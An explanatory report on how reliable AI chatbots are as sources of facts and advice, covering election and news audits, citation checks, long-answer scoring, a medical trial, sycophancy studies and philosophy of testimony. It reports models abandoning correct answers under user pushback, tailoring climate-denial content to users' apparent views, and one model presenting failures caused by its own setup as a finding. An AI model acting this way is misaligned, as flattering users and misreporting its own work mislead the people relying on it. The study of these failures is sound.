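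Assistants also repeat claims that were false when they were published. When asked for a guide to an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT gave the wrong congressional district, which it took from a small website that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site's owner, who described himself to Schaul and Duncan as "just a guy with a laptop", corrected the page. Assistants can repeat deliberate falsehoods too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes how Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated claims from a fake, Russia-linked video about James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas. The video appeared on 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas.

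Publishing a correction doesn't reliably stop models from repeating misinformation. Full Fact reported in August 2026 that several models gave misinformation about fake images and false claims both before and after its own fact checks appeared. In Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, however, 15 models predicted professional fact-checkers' ratings of more than 6,000 political claims more accurately when researchers supplied well-chosen evidence.

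Search can also turn a refusal into a wrong answer. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tests ten chatbots on false claims in circulation. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that the chatbots repeated the false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. NewsGuard linked the rise to web search, because the share of prompts the chatbots didn't answer fell from 31% to zero over the same year. Since they answered only 69% of prompts in 2024, the share of their answers that were false rose from about 26% to 35%, a much smaller increase than the near doubling across all prompts.

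An assistant can connect a fact to the wrong subject even when it has good pages to draw on. For an address in Wyoming, Claude introduced a list with "Here's what I can confirm" and named Curt Meier and Ana Cordova as the candidates for the US Senate. Meier was actually running for state treasurer, and Cordova for superintendent of public instruction.

Assistants also find different things depending on how directly someone asks. Utah asks mail voters for four digits of an identification number, but officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 responses mentioned the signature check. Of the 36 responses to broader questions about voting by mail, only nine mentioned the digits, and four of those explained the signature check. Voters who don't already know about the rule may therefore never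 hear of it.

### Whether citations support the answer

An assistant that searches the web usually gives links so the user can check its answer. A link doesn't help if its page doesn't exist or doesn't support the sentence beside it. In 2025, researchers found that both problems were common.

In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity was wrong on 37% and Grok 3 on 94%, and many of Grok's links led to error pages. Identifying an article from an excerpt is an unusual task, so these rates are weak evidence of how reliable the links in an ordinary answer are.

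In a 2025 article in Nature Communications, Kevin Wu and colleagues split language models' answers to medical questions into separate statements and checked each against the sources the model had cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the responses contained at least one unsupported statement. Such a statement may still be true, since the model may have learned it in training, but the user can't confirm it from the cited source.

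Audits of answers about the news found similar problems. In December 2024, 45 BBC journalists rated four assistants' answers to 100 news questions, and 51% of the answers had significant problems, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) then repeated the test with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. Their October 2025 report covers about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing. The countries, languages and questions differed from the first test, so the fall from 51% to 45% is weak evidence of improvement.

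All these figures are for models that have since been replaced. The ISD audit can't update them because it sorted the cited websites by type but didn't measure how often a page supported the sentence that cited it. It did find that the links are a poor guide to accuracy. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were the two most accurate models, but government sites made up 95% of GPT-5.5's 867 citations on ordinary voter questions and only 38% of Gemini's 2,648. A missing link is a more useful warning. When questions contained false claims, about 3% of the English responses had no linked source, compared with one in six of the Spanish responses.

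A citation can also support a false claim. ChatGPT's source for Burke County gave the same wrong district, so anyone who checked it might well have felt reassured. An official page would have served the voter better, but States United, a nonprofit that works on election rules, found that ChatGPT and Google's AI tools directed people to their state's official election site less than half the time.

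### Why the failure rates differ

The audits use very different standards for what counts as a wrong answer. The gap between the headline and the errors behind it is widest in a study of financial questions by Saturn, a British company that sells AI tools to financial advisers. Randall (2026) reports in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions about matters such as mortgages, pensions and inheritance tax, repeating each question five times. The 17 models still in service passed 43% of the time on average, and 12% of the time on the hardest questions, which combined several tax rules.

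To pass, a response had to contain every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. If an answer needs $n$ such elements and a model gets each one right with probability $r$, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{pass})=r^n$$

A model that gets each element right 85% of the time passes 44% of questions with five elements and 12% of those with thirteen, so a 43% pass rate is compatible with answers that get most elements right. More than half of the failures were omissions. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% of failures and outdated guidance for 2.3%, together about 5% of all responses. Other kinds of failure may also have included false statements, so 5% is a minimum for the share of responses containing them.

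A strict standard is reasonable for tax advice, because an omission can cost a saver as much as an error does. But "fails 57% of the time" doesn't mean that 57% of answers contain a falsehood. Saturn may also have an interest in the result, because its customers compete with free chatbots for people who want advice.

Which?, a British consumer organisation, scored assistants' answers to consumer questions out of 100 instead of passing or failing each one. TechRound lists scores of 64% for ChatGPT, 68% for Copilot and 55% for Meta AI. These scores look much better than Saturn's, even though the testers found serious mistakes. One question deliberately gave the annual allowance for ISAs, a type of tax-free savings account, as £25,000 instead of £20,000, and neither ChatGPT nor Copilot corrected it.

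Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, combined even more kinds of failure in a single figure. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of four chatbots' election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, while nearly 36% contained at least one factual error. This difference is easily lost when people retell the results, as when one of Forum AI's own experts wrote in the newsletter Anchor Change that the tools get fact-checking "wrong nearly every time".

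The table separates false or outdated statements from everything else that each audit counted as a failure.

| Audit | What counted as a failure | Failure rate | False or outdated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISD, voter questions in English | Outdated, inaccurate or incomplete | 29% | 12% |
| Innovating for the Public Good, voting logistics | Outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact | 14% | 14% |
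| EBU and BBC, news | Any significant issue, including sourcing | 45% | 20% |
| Forum AI, elections | Inaccuracy, bias or poor choice of sources | 90% | 36% |
| Saturn, personal finance | Any required element missing or wrong | 57% | At least 5% |

The two audits of voting rules have similar results when incomplete answers are excluded, but some of that agreement is luck, because the products, questions and months differed. The last column still varies, partly because longer answers have more room for errors.

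Error rates vary with the questions asked, even within one audit. In the October sample that Gardner describes, 5.1% of all answers contained a clear factual error, compared with 13.9% of answers about voting logistics. The ISD researchers chose states with recent rule changes, litigation or past controversies, and they warn that their rates don't estimate performance nationwide.

Results can also depend on which version of a product an auditor tests. In Saturn's audit, free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. Auditors often use an API because it lets them send thousands of questions automatically, but the consumer app may have different instructions and safeguards. ISD used an API for five of the six models it tested. The account used for testing can also vary. States United's *AI and Elections* describes tests of Google's AI both in a private session and through an account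 with a history of election-skeptic browsing.

Products also change between the test and the publication of its results, sometimes because of the test. OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT would display voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works from the autumn. ISD had collected its data in June. The Washington Post still found errors in October, and Amazon paused voter guides on its Alexa assistant after the newspaper's reporters contacted the company. Those guides were therefore already unavailable when readers saw their error rate. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) argues for continuous monitoring, which would at least show when such changes happen.

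Results also vary somewhat with who grades the answers. At ISD, a language model compared answers to voter questions with the reference, and seven analysts then assigned the final marks. Analysts are unlikely to disagree about a wrong election date, but they have to judge whether an answer omitted something a voter needed. The BBC's journalists also rated impartiality and how assistants handled the BBC's own reporting, which a reader might judge less strictly.

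When auditors ask several products the same questions in the same month and grade the answers the same way, the results are good evidence of which product did better on those questions. They can also prove that a specific failure occurs, such as the wrong deadline in Arizona. They are much weaker evidence of how often users are misled. Real users add details about themselves and ask follow-up questions, while the ISD researchers sent each question once, with no earlier conversation. The researchers also did not put the questions to people using an ordinary search engine or to election office staff, so it is unclear whether a voter who avoided the chatbot would have found the right deadline more often.

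## Tests of long answers and advice

An auditor can mark a voting deadline right or wrong because it is a single claim. A reply about how to treat a bad back may run to several hundred words and make dozens of claims. It can also be bad advice even if every sentence is true, because its quality depends on what the chatbot includes and leaves out, usually based only on what the person typed. This makes such a reply harder to score and to trust than a short answer.

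### Many claims in one answer

Suppose an answer makes 20 independent claims, each with a 98% chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is

$$0.98^{20}\approx 0.67$$

If one claim in 50 is false and errors are independent, about one in three 20-claim answers contains at least one falsehood. A 50-claim answer has a 36% chance of being entirely true. For a 20-claim answer to be entirely true 95% of the time, each claim would have to be true 99.7% of the time.

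The claims in a real answer aren't independent. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get the birthplace, the employer and the list of publications wrong together. The share of answers free of error would be 98% if every answer were either entirely true or entirely false, but only 60% if no answer had more than one error. Two studies of the same answers could correctly report error rates of 2% and 33% if one counted claims and the other counted answers.

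### How researchers score a long answer

The usual method is to split the answer into small claims and check each one. Luo, Peng and colleagues use a version called VeriScore in *Only Say What You Know* (2026). A language model first lists the claims in the answer, so "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes" becomes one claim about her birthplace and one about her prizes. A search engine then finds pages on each claim, and a language model judges whether the pages support it.

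An answer with one true claim would get full marks if the score were just the share of claims with support. VeriScore therefore also counts how much the answer tells the reader. Let $n$ be the number of claims, $S$ the number with support, and $K$ the number of correct claims a good answer is expected to contain. Then

$$P=\frac{S}{n}\qquad R=\min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right)\qquad \text{score}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

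The score is zero if no claim has support. Here are five possible responses to a question with $K=20$:

| Response | Claims | Supported | $P$ | $R$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 20 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Same answer without the unsupported claims | 16 | 16 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Answer twice as long | 40 | 32 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Very cautious answer | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
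| Refusal | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

The second and third responses get the same score, though one has no unsupported claims and the other has eight. This scoring may suit a student who wants an overview of a topic, but it is a poor guide for someone who will act on the answer, because any of the eight claims could affect their decision.

Checking claims against web pages can also give wrong results, because an obscure true claim may have no page to support it and a false claim may have several. The method gives every claim equal weight, so a reply with 20 true statements would get a perfect score even if it omitted the most important warning.

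### Why refusing works badly in long answers

When a model declines a short question it would have got wrong, nothing of value is lost, but refusing to give a long answer usually discards true claims along with the false ones. Luo and colleagues measured this loss on five sets of long-form questions, including requests for biographies. They compared unchanged models with models that used an existing abstention method and with models they had trained to select the reliable parts of an answer. The figures are average VeriScores out of 100.

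| Model | Unchanged | With abstention | Trained to select |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 37.9 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 30.2 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 44.2 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 24.2 | 71.8 |

If the answers that Llama 3.1 8B still gave were about as good as before, it must have refused roughly 60% of the questions.

The scoring rule guarantees part of this result. A refusal gets zero, the lowest possible score, so refusing can never raise a model's score. Kalai and colleagues criticise accuracy benchmarks for the same fault. Someone for whom a false claim would be very harmful might still prefer the model that refuses. But refusing the whole answer is clearly too crude when a model could drop four doubtful sentences and keep sixteen good ones.

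To teach models to do that, Luo and colleagues first had them write out their reasoning in steps. They scored each step by the share of its claims that search results supported, and labelled it reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the original answers, removing or softening whatever came from unreliable steps and adding nothing new. In a sample of 1,000 answers, this editing raised the average factuality score from 67.8% to 79.8%. Finally, the researchers trained the models to produce the labels and edited answers themselves.

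The full version of the method made the Qwen models' final answers 56–63% shorter. For the smaller models, this version included extra training from a stronger model. Much of the content in their earlier answers was evidently unreliable or unnecessary. The same kind of score was used for both training and testing, which could exaggerate the method's gains. However, training the models directly to maximise VeriScore helped less, and it slightly lowered the average for the two smaller Qwen models, so the gain probably doesn't come only from fitting the test.

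Supplying documents improved the models' biographies far more than any of this training did. Qwen3-8B's score on biographies rose from 39.9 to 84.4 when it was given retrieved pages, compared with 49.7 after training alone. On another question set, the documents added only two points. Biographies consist largely of arbitrary facts, which, according to the statistical theory, a model can't work out for itself. The models in these tests are small, so the scores are weak evidence of how often a leading chatbot errs in a long answer.

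### Medical advice with and without a user

A model can only give good advice if it knows the relevant facts about the person asking. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how much this matters in an Oxford-led randomised trial, published in Nature Medicine in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets an extremely severe headache at the cinema with friends. The five options, from least to most urgent, were self-care at home, a routine appointment, an urgent appointment, the emergency department, and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios before, listed the conditions that might explain each one.

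The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and assigned them at random to four groups. Three groups were given a chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o for one group, Llama 3 for another and Command R+ for the third. The fourth, the control group, could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each participant read one or two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 responses.

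The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

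People with a chatbot were less likely to name a relevant condition than the control group, which had none. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher, which implies that just under half of its responses did so. The chatbot groups chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, with no significant difference from the control group. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

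Even with the full scenario, the models were much worse at choosing a course of action than at naming conditions. They were right 56.3% of the time on average, ranging from 48.8% for Llama 3 to 64.7% for GPT-4o. The scoring for conditions was also lenient, since a model passed if any one of its suggestions was on the doctors' list.

Information was lost in both directions between participants and chatbots. Bean and colleagues examined 30 of the conversations, and in 16 of them the participant's first message left out details needed to identify the condition. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the chatbot. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Of the conditions that participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, so participants were barely better than chance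 at picking out the good suggestions. When a chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition, participants kept one in their final answers in at most about half of cases.

Small differences in wording could also greatly change the advice. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. The model's advice was to seek emergency care in one case and to lie down in a dark room in the other. In another conversation, a model's advice was to call part of an American phone number and then the Australian emergency line. Some participants noticed mistakes and steered the conversation away from them.

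Two tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues first tested the models on medical exam questions covering the same topics as the scenarios. The models did better on these questions than with participants in 26 of 30 comparisons, but their exam scores were largely unrelated to how well they did with people. The researchers then had a language model play the user. The chatbots did better with these simulated users than with real people, and the simulated users' results varied less and were only weakly correlated with real people's results.

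All three models date from 2024, so the trial is weak evidence about how well people do with a current chatbot. Better medical knowledge could improve the choice of action, but it had little room to improve the naming of conditions, since the models alone already scored close to 95% on that. A newer model might help more by asking about missing symptoms and ranking its suggestions. The participants were also pretending to be ill. A person who really has the headache knows how it feels and has a stronger motive to describe it fully, but may also be too ill or frightened to do so.

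The underlying difficulty remains with newer models. In the voting audit by de la Fuente and colleagues, chatbots seldom explained Utah's signature check unless asked about it directly, and a voter, like a patient, may not know which detail to bring up.

### When the user disagrees

What the user says can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user seems to believe or want. *Not One Belief*, a 2026 paper, recounts earlier findings on its causes. Perez and colleagues found that sycophancy grew with model size and with training on human ratings. Sharma and colleagues traced it partly to the ratings themselves, because people tend to prefer responses that agree with them.

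UNESCO and University College London tested how easily models can be made to abandon correct answers about climate science, and presented the results at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming to be experts, and finally by offering fabricated evidence. Every model abandoned some correct answers, and the researchers got some models to deny that carbon dioxide is the chief cause of global warming.

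Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points in all 15 models when their answers were challenged, according to InternetUA's *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Of the answers that changed, not of all answers, about eight in ten changed at the first objection. If the fall of 31 to 35 points covers the whole series of challenges, the first objection alone lowered accuracy by about 25 to 28 points.

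That is still enough to make "I don't think that's right" a bad way to check an answer. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, and the user challenges every answer. Suppose also that the model changes 33 of the right answers, in line with the climate test, and all ten wrong ones, which is a generous assumption. Then 33 of the 43 changed answers were right the first time, and a user who took every change as a correction would be wrong about three times in four.

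Earlier research had found that just asking "Are you sure?" makes models change their answers and lowers their accuracy. Most such tests both tell the model it is wrong and state a different answer. *Not One Belief* separates the two and finds that, for short factual questions, stating a different answer accounts for almost all of the effect on the model's answers. So someone who wants to check a date is better off not mentioning the date they have in mind. This is harder when a question has only two possible answers, since disagreeing with one amounts to stating the other.

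Models don't always give way to a sceptical user. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that when a user signals doubt about a scientific consensus, models do not resort to false balance (treating a settled question as open). Their responses fell into three types, which the paper calls reactive assertion, surface hedging and non-response. The two findings are compatible, because expressing doubt about a topic puts less pressure on a model than rejecting the answer it has just given.

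Users' apparent beliefs can influence a chatbot's answers even when the users don't argue for them. The campaign group Global Witness tested chatbots with invented users who had different outlooks. The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* (2025) reports that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok gave climate denial content to a user who seemed to be anti-science, and that ChatGPT's answers also varied with the user. The chatbots have had a year of updates since then, but the test still shows that two people can get different answers to the same question, and neither sees what the other was told.

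A model that abandons a right answer may have been unreliable on that fact even without pressure, or it may reliably answer correctly until someone pressures it. The MASK benchmark could distinguish these cases because it compares a model's neutral answers with its statements under pressure. It would count the first case as inaccuracy and the second as dishonesty. The more accurate models in that test were no more honest, so there is little reason to assume that a model will resist pressure just because it is more accurate.

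A user can roughly repeat this comparison by opening a new chat and asking the question again in neutral words. If the original answer comes back, the user's objection probably caused the change. The original answer could still be wrong, because models repeat some errors every time.

### Facts and judgement

The climate study also shows that accuracy falls when questions require more judgement. The best models answered 88% to 96% of textbook-style questions correctly, according to Global Issues. When asked whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a claim, even the best were right only 71% to 77% of the time.

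The largest gap was between questions about single policies and questions about combined ones. InternetUA reports that the best model scored 94.5% when judging how a single measure, such as a tax on coal, would affect global temperature by 2100. The researchers then asked whether two policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as the sum of their separate effects. Models averaged 33.8%, about what random guessing would give. The best model's score isn't directly comparable with an average across models, but the difference is too large for that to explain it. The second result is more relevant to policy advice, because a government adviser would rarely be asked about one policy in isolation.

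Accuracy also varied by language. Five of the models answered questions in 13 languages and averaged 88.6% correct in English, 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, and 78.3% in Swahili. They gave wrong answers nearly twice as often in Swahili as in English.

These tasks still have an answer key. The research group Epoch AI instead gave models some of its own work, which its staff graded by the standards they apply to one another. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

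Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that they would have rejected or sent back the models' work on every one of these tasks if a colleague had submitted it. A score of 65% therefore doesn't mean that the models could take over 65% of the work. The requirements that models met may also have been the easier ones. Models did better at coding and data analysis, where the task was clearly defined, than at tasks that called for judgement. For example, Fable 5.1 was given many of Epoch's graphics to learn from, but it produced a chart so crammed with information that its point was unclear.

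Checking an answer claim by claim can miss a wrong conclusion drawn from correct data. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A fact-checker comparing the text with the data would have passed the 22% figure, but the conclusion was wrong because Astra's setup caused the failures.

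Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so a user could not have predicted the gap from that index. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to review its own advice is a weak safeguard.

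The finding that no model passed any task slightly understates what the models can do. Epoch had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one at the first try. Staff now partly automate that step. Removing tasks once models master them will always make the models look worse than they are across the whole job. Epoch's work is also specialised, and it holds the models to the standard of a professional research group, which most requests for advice don't need to meet.

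### Where models match professionals

Two of the Claude models in the November round did reach the level Epoch expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. The same output fell short of what Epoch expects from an employee, so the verdict depends heavily on the standard. The result is modest but useful, because the people judging the work would otherwise have paid for it.

Bean and colleagues cite a study in which a language model working alone did better on diagnosis problems than doctors, whether or not the doctors had the model's help. Doctors with help did only marginally better than those without it. They also cite research in which reviewers rated clinical documents written by models as equal to or better than those written by doctors.

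Both measures give the model an advantage it lacks when a patient opens a chat. A written diagnosis problem already contains the symptoms somebody thought worth recording, and a clinical document summarises a case someone has already examined. The models in the Oxford trial also did very well at naming conditions when they had the whole scenario. Such comparisons don't test a doctor's skill at getting the story out of a frightened or forgetful patient. The results are therefore good evidence for asking a model about a fully described case, but weaker evidence for relying on it to discover what is missing.

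Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who had early access to Fable 5.2, writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the model is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do on a computer. He says it still falls well behind people in some important areas, but that the gaps are no longer about simple errors or hallucinations. Although this is one expert's impression rather than a measurement, it fits Epoch's results, where the recurring faults were in the models' emphasis and conclusions. Such faults are harder for a layperson to spot than a wrong date, because there is no single fact to look up.

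The evidence against chatbots as advisers is also incomplete, because the Oxford trial did not compare them with doctors. Participants without a chatbot used a search engine or what they already knew. The trial therefore shows that those chatbots were no better than what people usually do at home. It does not show how well a doctor would have done with the same incomplete messages, or how many participants could have reached a doctor outside office hours.

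## Arguments from comparison with human informants and advisers

People take most of what they know on someone else's word. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that this is unavoidable and often rational. One of his examples was a physics article with 99 authors, none of whom could have done or checked all the work alone. Someone who accepts its result has good reason to believe that other people have the evidence, but has no direct evidence for it themselves.

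If people may rely on experts in this way, perhaps they may rely on language models too. The argument needs three premises:

1. A person may take a knowledgeable informant's word on a question in the informant's field if the informant has a good record there, knows the limits of their own knowledge, has no motive to mislead and answers for mistakes.
2. For some class of questions, a language model meets the same four conditions.
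3. Nothing else about human informants matters to whether others may take their word.

People may therefore take a model's word on questions in that class. This conclusion is modest, since the class might be large or very small.

### When people may take each other's word

Philosophers use "testimony" for any case of one person telling another something, in court or out of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, they disagree about what justifies a listener in believing a speaker. Reductionists hold that the listener must have positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons can't themselves rest on testimony. Non-reductionists hold that people have a right to believe what others tell them unless something counts against it. Reductionism seems too strict for a traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel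 and knows nothing about the stranger's record, while non-reductionism seems too lax for someone reading an anonymous blog.

Premise 1 requires more than non-reductionists do, so they can easily accept it. Reductionists can accept it only if the listener has some first-hand evidence of the informant's record. Few chatbot users have much evidence of this kind, and they know how reliable a model is mainly from published scores, which are also testimony. A user can check some answers personally, but even 20 correct answers out of 20 are compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%.

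The traveller's case also shows that not all four conditions are necessary. The stranger will never be held responsible for a wrong turn, but most people would still follow the directions. People usually know their own street and have no reason to lie about it, and the traveller would soon discover any mistake.

### Whether a model meets the four conditions

An informant's good record is evidence of reliability only on questions like those the informant has already answered well. Elizabeth Fricker, in *Unreliable Testimony*, imagines a mechanic who reliably tells the truth about her car but is very wrong about driving directions. The mechanic is a reliable source if the method of forming beliefs is described as "believing the mechanic about cars", but not if it is described as "believing the mechanic". Philosophers call the problem of choosing between such descriptions the generality problem.

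The problem is acute for language models. "Geography" is too broad a class, because it includes both national capitals and the founding dates of villages. "Questions the model answers correctly" is useless as a class, because nobody can tell beforehand which questions belong to it. Premise 2 helps users only if they can recognise the class before seeing the answer, as they can with national capitals or the boiling points of common liquids.

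A mechanic also remains the same person from one year to the next, but a developer can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight. The chatbot's past accuracy is then evidence about a different model.

Hardwig wrote in 1991 that well-placed trust also requires experts to recognise where their expertise ends. Language models do this only partly, since they give some wrong answers with full confidence. Human experts misjudge their limits too, but they usually have a recognisable field. A tax lawyer asked about knee surgery will send the client elsewhere, while a chatbot will normally answer questions about both tax and surgery.

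One condition for trusting an adviser is that they have no motive to mislead. A model has no commission to earn, but its makers may have motives. *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller, 2020) describes call centres whose automatic message tells callers that they are third in line, when the designers chose that number only because they think it will keep callers waiting. Chatbot companies face a milder version of this temptation. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) warns that companies whose income depends on keeping users may have to choose between what users like now and what serves them in the long run. Sycophancy can also have the same effect as a motive to please, whether or not the model wants anything. The danger is greater when someone asks about a business plan they are obviously proud of than when they ask for a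 date in neutral words.

The hardest condition to meet is answering for mistakes. Sparrow et al. (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that asserting something is an action that only a moral agent can answer for. If machines can't be responsible for what they do, they can't be responsible for the quality of their claims, so a person has to take that responsibility. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* presents a dilemma in which either chatbots don't really speak or people need a broader notion of responsibility.

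A company can take responsibility for its chatbot, but mostly for its general quality rather than for each answer. Freiman and Miller discuss an objection by the philosopher Sanford Goldberg that relies on this distinction. When Sam takes his daughter's temperature, the manufacturer has vouched for the thermometer in general but not for the reading of 38.2°C, whereas Penny vouches for a particular claim when she tells Sam that the clinic is open.

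Freiman and Miller reply with the example of a police constable who wants to know how his wife is. His question passes through a paperboy, a woman hanging out laundry and a neighbour, and the answer "She's fine" comes back the same way. The paperboy vouches only for having passed on the message correctly, not for the wife's health. This reply works well for an assistant that copies an opening time from a clinic's website, but less well for a closed-book answer, because the model may not be passing on any message.

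### Whether a machine can testify

Premise 3 would be false if we could take only a person's word. This matters in practice because a presumptive right to believe testimony doesn't extend to instruments. Wheeler (2020) argues in *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots* that at least some robots can testify. According to a summary in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (2021), the non-reductionist view is that listeners need no special reason to believe a person and can blame a person who misleads them, but they always need a reason to rely on a watch and don't strictly blame it for being slow. Users may therefore start by believing a chatbot if it is more like the person, but they first need evidence that it works if it is more like the watch.

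Fricker (2023), in *Real and Fake Testimony*, classifies ChatGPT's output as fake testimony because it imitates an intentional act of communication without being one. She had earlier used the term for automated announcements at railway stations. According to Freiman and Miller, she accepted that passengers who learn that an airport announcement is automated have no less reason to believe it, because it relays something known.

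A useful test for a chatbot's answer is whether it came by a dependable route from people who know the facts. An airport loudspeaker announcement passes because it comes dependably from the people who know the departure times. An assistant's answer also passes when it correctly reads a deadline off an election office's page. When a model fills in a birthday that never appeared in its training data, the answer fails even if the date happens to be right.

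Freiman and Miller think Fricker dismisses such cases too quickly. They call a machine's output quasi-testimony if the designers built the machine to produce output that people experience much like testimony, and if the output conforms to a standard similar to the one for human testimony in the same setting. A spoken flight announcement qualifies, but an X-ray doesn't, because it isn't in words.

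They say "quasi" because they saw four differences between machines and people: machines couldn't be playful, kept to scripts, made different kinds of errors and had no moral worth. They expected these differences to last as long as machines ran on digital code, though they allowed that later developments might prove them wrong. They soon turned out to be wrong about the first two, since current chatbots make jokes and switch subjects easily.

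Other philosophers draw the distinction differently. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) denies that current models can assert anything, because they aren't cooperative speakers. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, puts beliefs that come from chatbots in a separate category, "technology-based" beliefs. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, bases the distinction on whether the user regards the system as a testifier or as an instrument.

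Whether a chatbot counts as a testifier probably makes little difference to how far people should trust it. Even if people have a right to believe testimony by default, they lose it when there is evidence that the speaker is unreliable on the subject, and there is plenty of public evidence that chatbots make things up. A user who knows this needs a reason to trust a particular kind of answer.

### Whether a good record is enough

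Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, so they can accept premise 3 and drop most of premise 1. To them, knowing one's limits, lacking bad motives and answering for mistakes matter only because they tend to make a source reliable. A model that is right often enough without them doesn't need them. This is why Ernest Sosa, a leading reliabilist, treats testimony as a kind of instrument. Marchal and colleagues also draw on reliabilism when they write that an AI system need not understand truth so long as it reliably tracks it. Vallor and Wu (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, observe that most people implicitly take this view of machine learning, which is partly why they use systems whose workings nobody can explain.

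One objection is that a record can't guide someone who doesn't know about it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rebecca, who is reliable, says that one road is congested, and Umar, who is unreliable, says that another is clear. The listener has no reason to prefer either of them, yet some versions of reliabilism imply that the listener is justified in believing Rebecca but not Umar. Someone choosing between two unfamiliar chatbots is in the same position. The more reliable chatbot may well give her more true beliefs, but she can't sensibly trust it more until she learns something about its record.

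Fricker distinguishes two kinds of reliability. A process is reliable in one sense if most of the beliefs it produces are true, and in a stricter sense if it could not easily have produced a false belief of the same kind. She examines whether knowledge requires the stricter kind. If it does, a listener needs what she calls an effective filter, which blocks every false statement the listener might easily encounter.

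Suppose a chatbot answers 98% of a user's questions correctly, but she cannot tell its errors from its right answers. By the strict standard, which requires that ability, she doesn't gain knowledge even from the correct answers. She hardly needs the ability for questions about national capitals, because the chatbot would not easily have given a false answer to those.

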